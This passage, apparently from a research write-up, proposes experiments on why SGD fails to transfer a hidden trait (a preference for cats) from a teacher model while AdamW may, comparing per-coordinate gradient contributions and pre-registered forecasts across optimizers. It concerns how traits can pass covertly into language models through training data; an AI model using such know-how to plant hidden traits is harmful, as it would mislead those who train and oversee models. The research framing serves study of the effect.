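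With this information, the recipe could show why SGD fails to transfer a preference for cats, which the experiments on hidden traits left open. The largest gradient coordinates may use up the step, or they may weaken the preference. One test is to add up the contributions to the cat score separately for the largest 10% of coordinates and for the rest. A total near zero for the largest coordinates would support the first explanation, and a clearly negative total would support the second.

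To test the recipe itself, one would train the same model on the same data with AdamW and with SGD, each at several learning rates, and forecast every run with both formulas. The forecasts should cover many traits, be fixed before anyone measures the trained models, and beat a simple baseline, such as the teacher's preference. Traits are most informative when the two formulas predict opposite changes. If each formula does better on its own optimizer's runs, then per-coordinate scaling explains part of what the models learned. If AdamW's formula does better on both optimizers' runs, as it did when used to choose data for Muon, it is the better estimator, and its success is little evidence of what Adam's scaling does to the trait.
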